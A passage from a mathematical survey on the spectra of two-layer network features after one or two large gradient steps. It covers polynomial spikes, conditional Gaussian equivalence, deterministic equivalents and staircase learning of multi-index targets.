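| 4 | 3/8 | N^(−0.34) | 0.04 | 0.01 |

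There are two spikes in the limit, but the count is less clear at finite width because the quadratic spike grows very slowly and the cubic one shrinks almost as slowly. The width would have to be about 3 × 10¹² for the quadratic spike to be ten times as large as the bulk. In practice, constants such as c₂ and the length of β determine which spikes are visible.

As α approaches 1/2, the thresholds get closer together and the number of spikes goes to infinity, so the expansion does not extend to the maximal update scaling.

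### A small feature error can be a large covariance error

The theorem bounds the error in F, but ridge regression uses FᵀF/n. Squaring the features multiplies the error by the spikes:

FᵀF/n − F_ℓᵀF_ℓ/n = [F_ℓᵀ(F − F_ℓ) + (F − F_ℓ)ᵀF_ℓ + (F − F_ℓ)ᵀ(F − F_ℓ)]/n.

The linear spike gives F_ℓ an operator norm of order N^α√n, so the first two terms on the right can be N^α times as large as the relative feature error.

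This can happen at α = 0.29, where F₂ leaves out the cubic spike, whose relative size is N^(−0.13). If c₃ is not zero, the product of the linear spike and the missing cubic spike does not cancel, because the vectors X̃β and (X̃β)^∘3 have a correlation of about 0.77. Its size in the covariance is N^(0.29−0.13) = N^0.16, which grows with N. At N = 10,000 that is an error of about 4, again ignoring constants, in a matrix whose bulk eigenvalues are of order one.

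The error is still small compared with the largest eigenvalue of the covariance, which is of order N^0.58. Each singular value of F/√n moves by an amount that tends to zero. Since the bulk singular values are bounded, their squares, the bulk eigenvalues of the covariance, also move by an amount that tends to zero. Applying Weyl's inequality directly to the covariance would give a bound too large to show this.

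For the regression error, Moniri and colleagues avoid the covariance altogether. For any readout b,

(1/n) |‖ỹ − Fb‖² − ‖ỹ − F_ℓb‖²| ≤ (1/n) ‖F − F_ℓ‖op ‖b‖ (‖ỹ − Fb‖ + ‖ỹ − F_ℓb‖),

where ỹ contains the fresh labels. The readout b = 0 already achieves a loss of ‖ỹ‖²/n, which is of order one. The ridge solution does at least as well, so it has bounded length and its residual is at most of order √n. The right side is then o(√n) · √n / n, which tends to zero. The strong spikes never enter, because a readout that put much weight on them would produce predictions far larger than the labels.

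This proves Theorem 4.1, which states that for every λ > 0, fitting the readout on F or on F_ℓ gives the same training loss, including the penalty, in the limit.

Theorem 4.2 gives the same conclusion for the test error, assuming that both test errors converge. Its proof adds ζ times the test error to the training loss and shows that the minimum of this sum is the same for F and F_ℓ for every ζ > 0. Suppose the two test errors had different limits. Minimising the training loss only over readouts whose test error is below some level between those limits would then raise the minimum for one set of features but not for the other. But the minima of the sum determine both constrained minima, and they are the same for F and F_ℓ, so the limits must be equal.

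### What the top singular vectors contain

The left singular vectors of F have one entry per input, so they show which functions of the input the strong directions represent. Theorem 3.2 of Moniri and colleagues states that the subspace spanned by the top ℓ left singular vectors converges to the span of

X̃β, (X̃β)^∘2, …, (X̃β)^∘ℓ.

The proof applies Wedin's theorem with the spikes as the signal and everything else, including all of F₀, as the perturbation. The weakest of the ℓ spikes outgrows the perturbation, although the perturbation does not vanish. The bound on the distance between the subspaces is the ratio of the perturbation's size to that spike's size. At α = 0.29 the bound is N^(−0.08), or 0.48 for N = 10,000.

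The proof also works only if the ℓ spike terms have rank ℓ, which requires c₁, …, c_ℓ to be nonzero. The stated conditions guarantee only that c₁ is nonzero. For example, tanh at α = 0.29 gives one spike rather than two.

For ℓ = 2, the two singular vectors approximately align with X̃β and its square, because a Gaussian variable and its square are uncorrelated. When a cubic spike appears, its singular vector aligns with the part of the cube that is perpendicular to the stronger spikes, because the cube itself is correlated with X̃β.

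### How much each spike reduces the error

A spike that grows without limit relative to the bulk becomes free for ridge regression to use: a very small readout weight is enough to exploit it, so the penalty on that weight vanishes. The regression behaves as if it had an extra, unpenalised feature v. With the notation Q = (F₀F₀ᵀ + λnI)⁻¹, the untrained features have training loss λỹᵀQỹ, and adding v lowers it by

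λ(ỹᵀQv)² / (vᵀQv).

For one spike, v = X̃β. Let ρ² again be the squared overlap of β with w⋆, and let A₁ be the training loss that the untrained features leave when the label is ⟨w⋆, x⟩ itself. The formula of Moniri and colleagues for 0 < α < 1/4 then reads

reduction in training loss = A₁g₁²ρ².

The spike removes a fraction ρ² of the loss due to the linear part of the target. Although η now goes to infinity, the network still fits none of the nonlinear part.

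For 1/4 < α < 1/3 and c₂ ≠ 0, the quadratic spike contributes a further reduction of

(4/3)A₂g₂²ρ⁴,

where g₂ is the second Hermite coefficient of the target and A₂ is the training loss that the untrained features leave on pure noise of variance one. Untrained features treat the quadratic part as noise, so its initial contribution to the loss is 2A₂g₂². The spike therefore removes a fraction (2/3)ρ⁴ of it.

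The power ρ⁴ appears because an error in direction affects a quadratic function more than a linear one. The factor 2/3 appears because the learned feature is proportional to z², while the target contains z² − 1, and the regression has no intercept to subtract the mean. Even with a perfectly accurate β, the regression misses a third of the quadratic part.

The reduction in test error in Theorem 4.5 depends on the target in the same way. It is Γ₁g₁²ρ² with one spike, and a second spike adds the term Γ₂g₂²ρ⁴, where Γ₁ and Γ₂ do not depend on the target.

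Both reductions vanish if the target has no linear part, because β is then only sampling noise and ρ² = 0. The spikes still appear in F, but they are powers of a direction unrelated to w⋆. The quadratic spike therefore does not help the network learn a target such as z² − 1, even though both are quadratic. The network learns a target's quadratic part only if the target also has a linear part, which aligns β with w⋆.

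### The staircase and the simulations

Between two thresholds, the limiting error does not depend on α or on a constant factor in η. The theoretical error, plotted against log η / log n, is a staircase that can drop at 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on. Moniri and colleagues compare this with earlier results in which networks learn the components of a target one after another during training, whereas here the sequence comes from varying the size of a single step.

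The simulations use centred ReLU, n = 1,000, N = 500, d = 300 and λ = 0.01. In the spectrum experiment, the target is H₁ + H₂ with noise of variance 0.5, and the step size is n^0.29 ≈ 7.4. Two singular values of F are isolated in the histogram, and their left singular vectors align with X̃β and (X̃β)^∘2.

This agrees with the predicted number of spikes, though the network is too small to test their predicted sizes. With these settings, the expansion gives a linear spike of about 2.7√n and a quadratic spike of about 0.75√n, while the largest singular value of the untrained features is about 1.4√n. The quadratic spike is not yet large compared with the bulk, so the leading-order formula alone would not predict the second outlier.

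Another simulation isolates the effect of the quadratic part by comparing two kinds of labels:

- H₁ plus Gaussian noise of variance one;
- H₁ + H₂/√2 without noise.

The linear part and the total label variance are the same in both cases, so β is equally accurate (ρ² = 0.625). The formulas predict the same gain from the linear spike in both cases. Only the labels with a quadratic part should gain from the quadratic spike, which should remove about 26 per cent of that part's contribution to the training loss.

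Training and test errors fell in both cases as α rose from 0 to 1/4. Between 1/4 and 1/3, the curves separated, as predicted, but the errors declined gradually, without clear flat sections or jumps. At n = 1,000, the interval from 1/4 to 1/3 covers step sizes from 5.6 to 10, and the next interval ends at 13.3. These intervals are too narrow to show distinct steps in the error curves, so the simulation is better evidence for the order in which the network learns the components than for the staircase.

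The theorems exclude the boundary exponents (k − 1)/(2k), where the new spike has the same order of magnitude as the bulk. A constant factor in η should affect the error there. In linear regression the error changes smoothly as a spike grows, so each jump of the staircase is probably a smooth curve in that constant. It would appear as a jump because changing the constant does not change the exponent.

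### Entrywise functions of other spiked matrices

The same thresholds appear in matrices that have nothing to do with gradient descent. Guionnet, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Spectral Phase Transitions in Non-Linear Wigner Spiked Models*, took an N × N symmetric matrix Z of independent noise, added the signal γxxᵀ/√N with entries of x of order one, and applied a function f to every entry. Let k⋆ be the smallest k ≥ 1 for which the average kth derivative of f over the noise is nonzero. For Gaussian noise, this is the information exponent of f. The signal becomes comparable to the noise when

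γ = γ₀N^((k⋆−1)/(2k⋆)),

with the same exponent as in the network. After centring and division by √N, the matrix then behaves like ordinary noise plus a rank-one spike along x^∘k⋆, and the usual BBP transition follows as γ₀ grows.

For f(t) = |t| and Gaussian noise, k⋆ = 2 and the exponent is 1/4. If the entries of x are also standard Gaussian, the predicted transition is at γ₀ ≈ 0.71. With N = 10,000, the signal must then exceed about 7.1, compared with 1 when the matrix is observed directly. For f(t) = t³ − 3t, the exponent is 1/3. In simulations of both functions, the curves for different N collapsed onto the predicted curve after this rescaling. For smooth functions, the error in the rank-one approximation falls as N^(−1/(2k⋆)) up to logarithms, so a larger k⋆ requires much larger matrices for the same accuracy.

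Feldman (2023) independently found the same exponents in *Spectral Properties of Elementwise-Transformed Spiked Matrices*, for both rectangular and symmetric matrices and without requiring the function f to be continuous. When the average slope of f is nonzero, a signal of fixed strength survives the transformation but becomes weaker relative to the noise. For Gaussian noise, the threshold is divided by the square root of the linear share of f's variance. Centred ReLU has a linear share of 73 per cent, so it raises the threshold by 17 per cent. Feldman's simulations with a 5,000 × 2,500 matrix closely matched this prediction.

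Applying a function to each entry of the matrix can also help recover the signal. With Cauchy noise, which is very heavy-tailed, the top singular vectors of the raw matrix contain no information about the signal. Setting all entries larger than about 2 in absolute value to zero makes the signal recoverable.

A network differs from these models in two ways. The entries of X̃W₀ᵀ are dependent because they share inputs and weight vectors. Also, since μ₁ ≠ 0, the linear spike always appears first, and the higher-degree spikes appear alongside it instead of replacing it.

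Moniri and Hassani (2024) study several spikes at once in *Signal-Plus-Noise Decomposition of Nonlinear Spiked Random Matrix Models*. They again consider a symmetric matrix, and their expansion has the form of Theorem 3.1, with one signal term for each power of x up to ℓ. The noise need not be Gaussian. Its entries may also have different distributions, and a signal term can then have rank above one.

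Their theorem also includes the lower boundary of each interval, which the network theorem leaves out. For a signal with entries ±1/√n, they show that a BBP transition occurs there, with an eigenvalue leaving the bulk once the constant factor is large enough. This supports a smooth transition for networks too, but does not prove it, because the dependent entries of X̃W₀ᵀ would need a separate argument. Moniri and Hassani (2024) also point out that even powers of x lose the signs of its entries. Recovering the signs requires an odd power, which may need a signal that grows faster with n.

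### Inputs from a Gaussian mixture

The 2025 paper *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step* extends the polynomial picture to inputs from a mixture of Gaussians. In its main theorems, each component has mean zero and a covariance equal to the identity plus a fixed-rank matrix. The degree of the polynomial now depends on d^b, the product of the plain step size and the largest eigenvalue ‖Σ‖op of the input covariance, rather than on the step size alone.

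The argument conditions on which component an input belongs to and on its projections onto β and the covariance spikes. Given these few quantities, the rest of the input acts on the units like ordinary random noise, and Gaussian equivalence applies. The paper then shows that if

(m − 2)/(m − 1) < b < (m − 1)/m

for a whole number m, one can replace the activation by its Hermite expansion up to degree m − 1, plus independent noise, without changing the limiting training error. The same holds for the test error under an additional assumption.

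For isotropic inputs, b = α + 1/2. At α = 0.29, the condition gives m = 5, a polynomial of degree four, whereas Moniri and colleagues need only degree two. The two results are compatible because the mixture theorem gives a degree that is sufficient but not always necessary. Its proof requires the first neglected power of each unit's shift to be smaller than 1/N. For the operator norm, this power only needs to be smaller than 1/√N, because a rank-one matrix with entries that small is negligible next to the bulk.

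In simulations with 1,000 samples and 1,000 input dimensions, the polynomial model closely matched the test error of networks with ReLU, tanh and sigmoid units. With b fixed, the error was lower when the product came mainly from a large input eigenvalue than when it came mainly from a large step.

The paper also tested two classification tasks on images from a generative model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. A low-degree polynomial model had almost the same test error as the network. Before training, however, the paper centred and rescaled the images of each class and added noise to meet the theorem's assumptions on the covariance. The experiment therefore shows that the images need not be exactly Gaussian, but does not test the theory on unprocessed data.

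## The largest stable step size: the bulk itself changes

At α = 1/2 the step shifts each hidden unit's input by an amount that no longer shrinks with the width. The polynomial spikes of every degree now have the same relative size, √N, so the expansion can no longer be limited to a few of them. The expansion's mixed terms, which were negligible for smaller α, are now of the same order as the untrained features, so they change the bulk of the feature covariance.

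If all the initial readout weights equal 1/√N, every hidden unit's input shifts by the same amount, rκ. Here r is the spike strength in the spiked random features model, and κ = ⟨v, x⟩, where v is the unit vector along the spike in input space. This κ is a standard Gaussian variable, unrelated to the earlier uses of κ. The polynomial spikes then all multiply the same vector across hidden units, so they add up to a single nonlinear function of κ.

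### Features given the projection on the spike

Cui and colleagues analyse the features by holding κ fixed. Write x = κv + x⊥, with x⊥ perpendicular to v. In a network with first-layer weights W̄ plus the spike, the input to unit j is

rκ + κ⟨w̄ⱼ, v⟩ + ⟨w̄ⱼ, x⊥⟩.

The first term is the same for every unit, the second is of order 1/√d, and the third is Gaussian with variance close to the bulk variance c. For fixed κ this is an ordinary random features model whose activation is σ(z + rκ), so the Hermite argument for untrained features applies again. Result 3.2 replaces the feature vector with

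μ₀(κ)𝟏 + μ₁(κ)W̄x + μ₂(κ)ξ,

where 𝟏 is the vector of ones, ξ is independent standard Gaussian noise, and, for z Gaussian with variance c,

μ₀(κ) = E[σ(z + rκ)],

μ₁(κ) = E[zσ(z + rκ)]/c,

μ₂(κ)² = E[σ(z + rκ)²] − μ₀(κ)² − cμ₁(κ)².

Ridge regression has the same limiting test error on both sets of features, a result called conditional Gaussian equivalence. If r = 0 and c = 1, the coefficients are constants and the result reduces to ordinary Gaussian equivalence. If r > 0, the features are Gaussian for each value of κ, but their overall distribution is a mixture of infinitely many Gaussians rather than a single Gaussian.

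For the error function the first two coefficients have closed forms. Since erf(t) = 2P(g ≤ t) − 1 for a Gaussian variable g of variance 1/2, averaging over z simply adds c to that variance. This gives

μ₀(κ) = erf(rκ/√(1 + 2c)),

and differentiating with respect to rκ gives

μ₁(κ) = (2/√(π(1 + 2c))) · exp(−r²κ²/(1 + 2c)).

With r = c = 1, the conditional mean rises from 0 at κ = 0 to 0.90 at κ = 2, while the linear coefficient falls from 0.65 to 0.17 because the units saturate.

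### What the fitted network can express

With the factor 1/√N absorbed into the readout â, the network's prediction is

mμ₀(κ) + ζκμ₁(κ) + μ₁(κ)⟨h, x⊥⟩ + noise,

where m is the sum of the readout weights, ζ = âᵀW̄v, and h is the part of W̄ᵀâ perpendicular to v. Along the spike, the network can combine two nonlinear functions, μ₀(κ) and κμ₁(κ). In the perpendicular directions it can only fit a linear function, although the slope of that function varies with κ. If v is not perfectly aligned with w⋆, part of a nonlinear target therefore remains out of reach however large n/d is.

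With perfect alignment, Cui and colleagues bound the test error at the best ridge penalty between two approximation errors:

min E[(g(κ) − b₁μ₀(κ) − b₂κμ₁(κ))²] ≤ error ≤ min E[(g(κ) − b₁μ₀(κ))²],

with the minima taken over b₁ and b₂. Ridge regression reaches the upper bound as λ → ∞. Giving every unit the readout weight b₁/N produces b₁μ₀(κ), and the squared length of this readout is only b₁²/N, so even a large penalty barely affects it. The same penalty suppresses everything else.

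For erf units with target g = sin and c = 1, the best linear function of the input has error 0.064. At r = 1, using μ₀ alone reduces the error to 0.022, and using both functions reduces it to 0.0032. At r = √3, μ₀ alone gives a lower error of 0.0084, but adding the second function only reduces it to 0.0082. The best step size therefore depends on the target and on how much of the available function space the regression can use.

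If the target is also erf, then μ₀(κ) equals the target when r = √3, and the error can be zero. With a very large first batch, r = √3 requires η ≈ 4.1√N. The paper's stated step size for this case does not agree with its formula for r.

### A proved separation from kernels

Ba and colleagues had already proved that a step of this size can beat the lower bound for kernel methods, without computing the exact error. Their argument uses the number

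τ⋆ = inf E[(g(κ) − E_z[σ(z + tκ)])²],

where z is standard Gaussian and the infimum is over all real t. Their initial readout weights are Gaussian, so different units receive different shifts. For any fixed value of η/√N, some of the units have a shift close to the best tκ, and a readout that averages over those units has an error close to τ⋆. This shows that a good readout exists. Theorem 11 then shows that ridge regression finds one nearly as good.

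The theorem assumes a bounded activation and n₀ = n. If n/d exceeds some constant, the test error satisfies

R₁(λ) ≤ 10τ⋆ + C(√(τ⋆d/n) + d/n)

with probability tending to one. The penalty λ has to grow with the sample size, roughly between n^ε and n^(1−ε) for a small ε > 0. As in the upper bound of Cui and colleagues, the large penalty leaves the conditional mean usable and suppresses the rest.

For erf units and an erf target, τ⋆ = 0, so the error falls at least as fast as d/n, while the kernel methods covered by the earlier lower bound cannot reach an error below 0.040. For tanh units and a tanh target, the error also falls below the kernel bound once n/d is large enough. Ba and colleagues illustrate the erf case with d = 1,024, N = 2d, λ = 0.001 and label noise of standard deviation 0.1, for step-size exponents between 0 and 1/2.

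They stress that the separation holds only for some pairs of activation and target. The theorem shows a separation only if the nonlinear part of the target has mean square above 10τ⋆, and they did not try to optimise the factor 10. The trained network may still beat the kernels for other pairs, but the theorem does not prove it.

### The exact test error and the learning curves

Result 3.3 of Cui and colleagues replaces the bound with a formula. With perfect alignment and no label noise, the test error is

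E[(g(κ) − mμ₀(κ) − ζκμ₁(κ))² + q₁μ₁(κ)² + q₂μ₂(κ)²].

The first term is the error along the spike. q₁ = ‖h‖² measures the size of the linear function that the regression wrongly fits in the perpendicular directions, and q₂ = ‖â‖² measures how much the feature noise contributes. With imperfect alignment, the formula also depends on the overlap of h with the rest of w⋆. All these quantities solve a closed system of scalar equations whose inputs are n/d, N/d, λ, c, r, the alignment, σ and g.

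Cui and colleagues derived the system with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics. The aim is to calculate the average of log Z, where Z is an integral over all possible readouts, weighted towards those with low training loss. They first calculate the average of Zˢ for whole numbers s, which amounts to studying s copies of the readout on the same data. They then extend the result to s → 0, where (Zˢ − 1)/s tends to log Z. They do not prove that this extension is valid or that the copies are interchangeable, which the derivation also assumes.

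The simulations tested the formula on networks that had actually taken a gradient step:

- With tanh units, d = 2,000 and a plain step of size d, the theory closely matched the test errors for a tanh target (λ = 0.01) and a sine target (λ = 0.1), averaged over five runs. More first-stage samples gave lower errors. On the sine target, the untrained network stayed well above the linear bound of 0.064, while trained networks got below it.
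- With tanh units and target, d = N = 2,000, n = 2d, λ = 0.01 and a plain step of 2.5N, the untrained network's output along w⋆ was a straight line. After a step on 2.5d samples it closely followed the tanh curve.
- With tanh units, a sine target, d = 5,000, n₀ = 1.5d, n = 1.2d and λ = 0.1, wider networks tended to have lower errors. This happened even though widening the network at a fixed plain step weakens the spike.

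In a separate comparison, Cui and colleagues set the spike strength by hand instead of training the first layer. With d = N = 2,000 and λ = 0.1, r = 0.2 already gave a clearly lower error than r = 0.

### The deterministic equivalent

Dandi and colleagues (2024) later proved the large-batch case, in which n₀ is at least d^(1+ε), the bulk variance is one, and the spike points along w⋆. The replica formula for n₀ proportional to d, which the learning curves use, still depends on the replica method and the isotropic model of the bulk.

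Their proof also begins by conditioning on κ and approximating the covariance of the features by that of a linear model. Next, it averages over the fresh inputs by leaving out one example at a time, and then over the initial weights. Together, these averages give a deterministic equivalent of the feature covariance. A small extra term in the resolvent generates the quantities needed for the test error.

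The conditional mean needs separate treatment because it is the same for all units with the same readout weight. Dandi and colleagues therefore split the features into the average over each such group of units and a remainder F̃, and append the label as an extra feature. For a single readout value, the equivalent of the bulk F̃ᵀF̃/n has three unknowns, b, V and ν, which solve

b = (N/d) / (V/(1 + Vb) + ν − z),

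V = E[μ₁(κ)²/(1 + χ(κ))],

ν = E[μ₂(κ)²/(1 + χ(κ))],

where χ(κ) = (d/n) · b · [μ₁(κ)²/(1 + Vb) + μ₂(κ)²].

The equations take as inputs n/d, N/d, the two coefficient functions and a number z outside the spectrum. They use the scaling FᵀF/n instead of the paper's FᵀF/N, and they correct a factor of N/d in the paper's printed V, ν and spectral formula.

Given V and ν, the resolvent of the bulk behaves like (VW₀W₀ᵀ + (ν − z)I)⁻¹, and b is the trace of that matrix divided by d. The factor 1 + χ(κ) plays the same role as 1 + δ in ridge regression. While 1 + δ is the same for every sample, 1 + χ(κ) depends on κ because the variance of the features does.

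The normalised trace of the bulk resolvent, which determines the limiting histogram of eigenvalues, converges to (d/N)b(z). Theorem 4.6 also covers the full resolvent G, which includes the group averages and the label. It gives the limit of Tr(AG) for every sequence of fixed matrices A whose singular values have a bounded sum, including projections onto individual directions. The equivalent depends on the initial weights only through W₀w⋆. Setting z = −λ yields the test error in Theorem 4.8 as an average over κ of a function of a few scalars.

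With k different readout values, V becomes a k × k matrix, and b and ν become vectors of length k. The theorem assumes that the activation is odd and that the functions μ₁ for the different readout values are linearly independent. The second assumption excludes the common choice of readout signs ±1, because μ₁(−κ) = μ₁(κ) for an odd activation.

### A different bulk and a few very large eigenvalues

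Dandi and colleagues (2024) studied ReLU units with a sine target, one readout value, n = 0.8d and a plain step of 3.3d. Training widened the bulk and lengthened its upper tail, and the theoretical curve matched the simulated histogram. They interpret the new shape as a merger of the untrained bulk with some of the polynomial spikes.

Conditional Gaussian equivalence explains this more directly. For ReLU, μ₁(κ) is the probability that a unit is active. At r = 1 it is 0.98 for an input with κ = 2 and 0.02 for one with κ = −2, whereas before training it was 0.5 for every input. The rows of F̃ therefore have very unequal variances, which stretches the spectrum.

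The direction of the change depends on the activation, as the limit of many samples shows. If n is much larger than N, the bulk is close to E[μ₁(κ)²]W₀W₀ᵀ + E[μ₂(κ)²]I. For N = d and r = 1 this gives:

| Activation | Bulk before the step | Bulk after the step | Largest eigenvalue after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.091 to 1.09 | 0.058 to 1.39 | 0.609N |
| erf | 0.040 to 1.74 | 0.051 to 1.16 | 0.262N |

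The bulk widens for ReLU but narrows for erf, because erf units saturate and their linear part shrinks. Yet erf is the activation for which a large step can learn an erf target perfectly. Dandi and colleagues connect their result to the observation that longer tails often accompany better generalisation, but in this model generalisation can improve without a longer tail.

The last column comes from the conditional mean, which adds a rank-one term with eigenvalue N·E[μ₀(κ)²] to the feature covariance. For N = 10,000 and erf units, this eigenvalue is about 2,600, more than a thousand times the edge of the bulk. For ReLU, about a quarter of the large eigenvalue was already present before training because the activation has a nonzero mean.

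Dandi and colleagues call these very large eigenvalues spurious because they arise from the nonzero mean of the features and a finite set of readout values. They are still informative, because the corresponding left singular vector of F has entries close to μ₀(κᵢ), up to scaling, and so contains the nonlinear function of the target direction that ridge regression uses most easily.

### Why varied readout weights help

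A unit whose initial readout weight is ω/√N shifts by ωrκ, so its conditional mean is μ₀(ωκ). Different readout weights therefore stretch the same function by different amounts, and with k values the network can combine up to 2k functions of κ:

μ₀(ωκ) and κμ₁(ωκ), for each value ω.

For erf units with one value, the conditional mean is a single increasing sigmoid. Dandi and colleagues (2024) note that two values allow combinations that rise, fall and rise again. As the number of values grows, the means μ₀(ωκ) act like the hidden units of a random features network with one-dimensional input κ. Cui and colleagues point out that such networks can approximate a large class of functions.

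If the activation is odd, every function in this class is odd in κ, so the network cannot learn the even part of a target however many readout values it has. Using both ω and −ω adds nothing new. Adding bias terms removes this restriction, because the functions can then be shifted as well as stretched.

Dandi and colleagues illustrate the benefit with ReLU units, a tanh target, N = 2,048 = 1.5d and λ = 0.01, averaged over five runs. They compare three sets of values for the spike's entries across hidden units:

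- 1 for every unit;
- 1 for 90 per cent of the units and −1 for the rest;
- 1 for 70 per cent of the units, and −0.5, 1.5 and −2 for 10 per cent each.

The test error dropped markedly when there was more than one value, and the theory matched the simulations even though ReLU is not odd.

This example is of little use for judging nonlinear expressivity, however. A ReLU unit without a bias equals z/2 + |z|/2, so the odd part of the network's output is always linear in the input. Because the tanh target is odd, no choice of readout values can bring the error below 0.027, the error of the best linear function. With the single value 1, the step tilts every unit towards w⋆, so nearly all of them are inactive when κ is strongly negative. The network can no longer represent even a linear function of κ, and the lower bound of Cui and colleagues gives an error of at least 0.17. Varying the weights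 by adding units with the value −1 restores the linear function that the large step had removed, since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z.

Gaussian readout weights take infinitely many values, so Theorem 4.6 does not cover them. Dandi and colleagues expect the matrix V to become a function of two readout values in the limit of infinitely many values. They leave open how the growing number of large eigenvalues combines with the bulk.

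### The trained kernel as the initial one plus a target-dependent part

Lobo and colleagues approach Gaussian readout weights from the other side, by averaging over infinitely many hidden units. The initial kernel k₀(x, x′) is the average of σ(⟨w, x⟩)σ(⟨w, x′⟩) over Gaussian weights w with covariance I/d. After the step, they approximate the distribution of the weights by a Gaussian with covariance

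(A·I + B·w⋆w⋆ᵀ)/d,

where A tends to one for α < 1/2 and B is the strength of the spike. The trained kernel is then the initial kernel applied to inputs that have been stretched along w⋆. Expanding it in powers of B/d gives

k₁(x, x′) = k₀⁽ᴬ⁾(x, x′) + (B/2d)·S(x, x′) + R(x, x′),

where k₀⁽ᴬ⁾ is the initial kernel with weight variance A/d. With t = ⟨w⋆, x⟩ and t′ = ⟨w⋆, x′⟩, the target-dependent part S is the average over w of

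2tt′σ′(⟨w, x⟩)σ′(⟨w, x′⟩) + t²σ″(⟨w, x⟩)σ(⟨w, x′⟩) + t′²σ(⟨w, x⟩)σ″(⟨w, x′⟩).

The factor B/d is of order N^(2α−1), and the remainder R has operator norm of order N^(4α−2). Ignoring constants, these are about 0.16 and 0.025 at α = 0.4 and N = 10,000.

The target-dependent part can have a large effect on learning even when it looks negligible beside the initial kernel. For ReLU, each linear function of the input has an initial eigenvalue of about 1/(4d). By Theorem 5.3 of Lobo and colleagues, the step adds B/(4d) to the eigenvalue of ⟨w⋆, x⟩, while the eigenvalues of the perpendicular linear functions change only by the factor A. The eigenvalue of ⟨w⋆, x⟩ therefore grows by a factor of about 1 + B, which is of order N^(2α). The leading eigenfunction, initially proportional to the length of x, also gains a small quadratic component along w⋆.

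In simulations with d = 300 and a target with linear, quadratic and sine terms, the test error of a 400-unit ReLU network approached that of ridge regression with the trained kernel. The kernel had the advantage of using the true w⋆, which the network had to learn.

The expansion assumes α < 1/2. At α = 1/2, B/d stays constant, and Lobo and colleagues note that the higher-order terms appear to remain relevant. The Gaussian approximation of the weights still holds there, so one can combine it with the conditional means above. For an activation with mean zero, the leading part of the kernel is then

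E_ω[μ₀(ωκ)μ₀(ωκ′)],

with ω standard Gaussian and r² = B/d. This is the same family of stretched functions as before, now with a continuous range of readout values.

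## Second and later gradient steps

After one gradient step on a number of samples proportional to d, the only nonlinear functions the network can fit are those that involve a single learned direction. Further steps can add directions because the second gradient depends on the direction learned in the first step.

### What one step can reach

Dandi and colleagues (2023) worked out which directions a single step finds when the target depends on several. For a target with mean zero, the expected gradient of hidden unit j, without its readout weight, begins

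c₁E[yx] + 2c₂E[yxxᵀ]wⱼ + …

The first term is the same vector for every unit, and it vanishes if the target has no linear part. The second term differs between units, so together the units could cover several directions. But it is about √d times smaller than the first, because a random wⱼ has little overlap with any fixed direction. It only becomes comparable to the sampling noise at n₀ ≈ d², which is 100 million samples when d = 10,000. Even then the first term dominates, and one has to remove it before the units can align with the other directions, for instance by training on the residuals of a linear regression.

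A target that depends on several directions requires on the order of d^ℓ samples, as a single-index target does, where ℓ is the lowest degree at which the target has a nonzero Hermite coefficient. With that many samples and a step d^((ℓ−1)/2) times larger than the maximal update scaling, the units cover all the directions that appear at degree ℓ. For ℓ = 1 there is only one such direction.

Learning one direction can help fit a function of two directions. On the target x₁ + x₁x₂, one gradient step learns only the x₁ direction, but the readout can then fit x₁x₂ because, given x₁, the product is linear in x₂. On x₁ + x₂x₃, the step also learns x₁, but this doesn't help the readout fit x₂x₃. In simulations with d = 256, Dandi and colleagues (2023) found that one step gave a much lower test error than random features on the first target and no improvement on the second.

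### Learning directions in sequence

A second step can turn that linear dependence on x₂ into a learned direction. Once the first t steps have learned a subspace U, the target's slope can be averaged over the remaining directions with the projection of x on U held fixed. Step t + 1 adds every direction in which this average slope is nonzero for some value of the projection. Dandi and colleagues (2023) proved this for any fixed number of large steps, each on a fresh batch of order d samples. Their theorem assumes polynomial activations and targets and a fixed number of hidden units, so it does not cover the proportional limit.

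The target x₁ + x₂ + x₁² − x₂² shows how the rule works. With u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, it becomes

√2u + 2uv.

The first step learns u. For fixed u, the target is linear in v with slope 2u, so the second step learns v. Changing one sign in the target gives x₁ + x₂ + x₁² + x₂², which equals √2u + u² + v². For fixed u, the average slope in v is now zero, and no fixed number of steps on fresh batches of this size will learn v. ReLU networks with 256 units, trained at d = 512, behaved as predicted on two similar targets. On one, the gradient turned towards a new direction at the second step, and on the other it stayed close to the first direction.

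Stochastic gradient descent with one sample per step also learns such staircase targets from order d samples, but it needs order d steps. The large batches replace these many small updates with a few that are easy to compute in parallel.

### The weights after two steps

Moniri and Hassani (2026) extend the analysis to networks whose width is proportional to d. They take two gradient steps of sizes η₁ = N^α₁ and η₂ = N^α₂, with both exponents below 1/2. Their loss is the correlation between the labels and the network's output. In the scaling used here, the output stays small at these step sizes, so the gradient of this loss is close to that of the squared error.

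The first step shifts the input of unit j from z to z + δ, with δ = η₁μ₁aⱼ⟨β, x⟩. The second gradient weights each example by the slope of the activation at the shifted input, and the average of that slope over z is

E[σ′(z + δ)] = c₁ + 2c₂δ + 3c₃δ² + …

Each power of δ contributes one rank-one matrix to the weights. For the power k it is

(k + 1)cₖ₊₁μ₁ᵏ η₂η₁ᵏ a^∘(k+1) bₖᵀ, with bₖ = (1/n₀) Σᵢ yᵢ⟨β, xᵢ⟩ᵏxᵢ,

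where the sum runs over the second batch. The vector b₀ is the label-weighted average of the inputs, as in the first step. For k ≥ 1, each input also carries a power of the linear prediction ⟨β, xᵢ⟩ that the first step learned.

The number of spikes follows from their sizes. The vector a^∘(k+1) has length of order N^(−k/2) and bₖ has length of order one, so the operator norm of the matrix is of order

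N^(α₂ + kα₁ − k/2) = N^(α₂ − k(1/2 − α₁)).

It fails to vanish exactly when k ≤ α₂/(1/2 − α₁). Theorem 4 of Moniri and Hassani accordingly gives

W₂ = W₀ + μ₁a(η₁β + η₂b₀)ᵀ + (the matrices for k = 1, …, Λ) + Δ₂, with Λ = ⌊α₂/(1/2 − α₁)⌋,

where ⌊·⌋ rounds down and Δ₂ vanishes in operator norm. The theorem assumes a polynomial activation, and Λ cannot exceed its degree minus one.

The count Λ does not include the first-step spike. That spike and the k = 0 part of the second step both have the vector a as a factor, so they merge into one rank-one matrix. The weights can therefore have up to Λ + 1 spikes, with one fewer for each cₖ₊₁ that equals zero.

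For α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.4, the formula gives Λ = 0.4/0.2 = 2:

| Power k | Order of the operator norm | Coefficient needed | Present for tanh? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | N^0.4 | c₁ | yes |
| 1 | N^0.2 | c₂ | no |
| 2 | N^0 | c₃ | yes |
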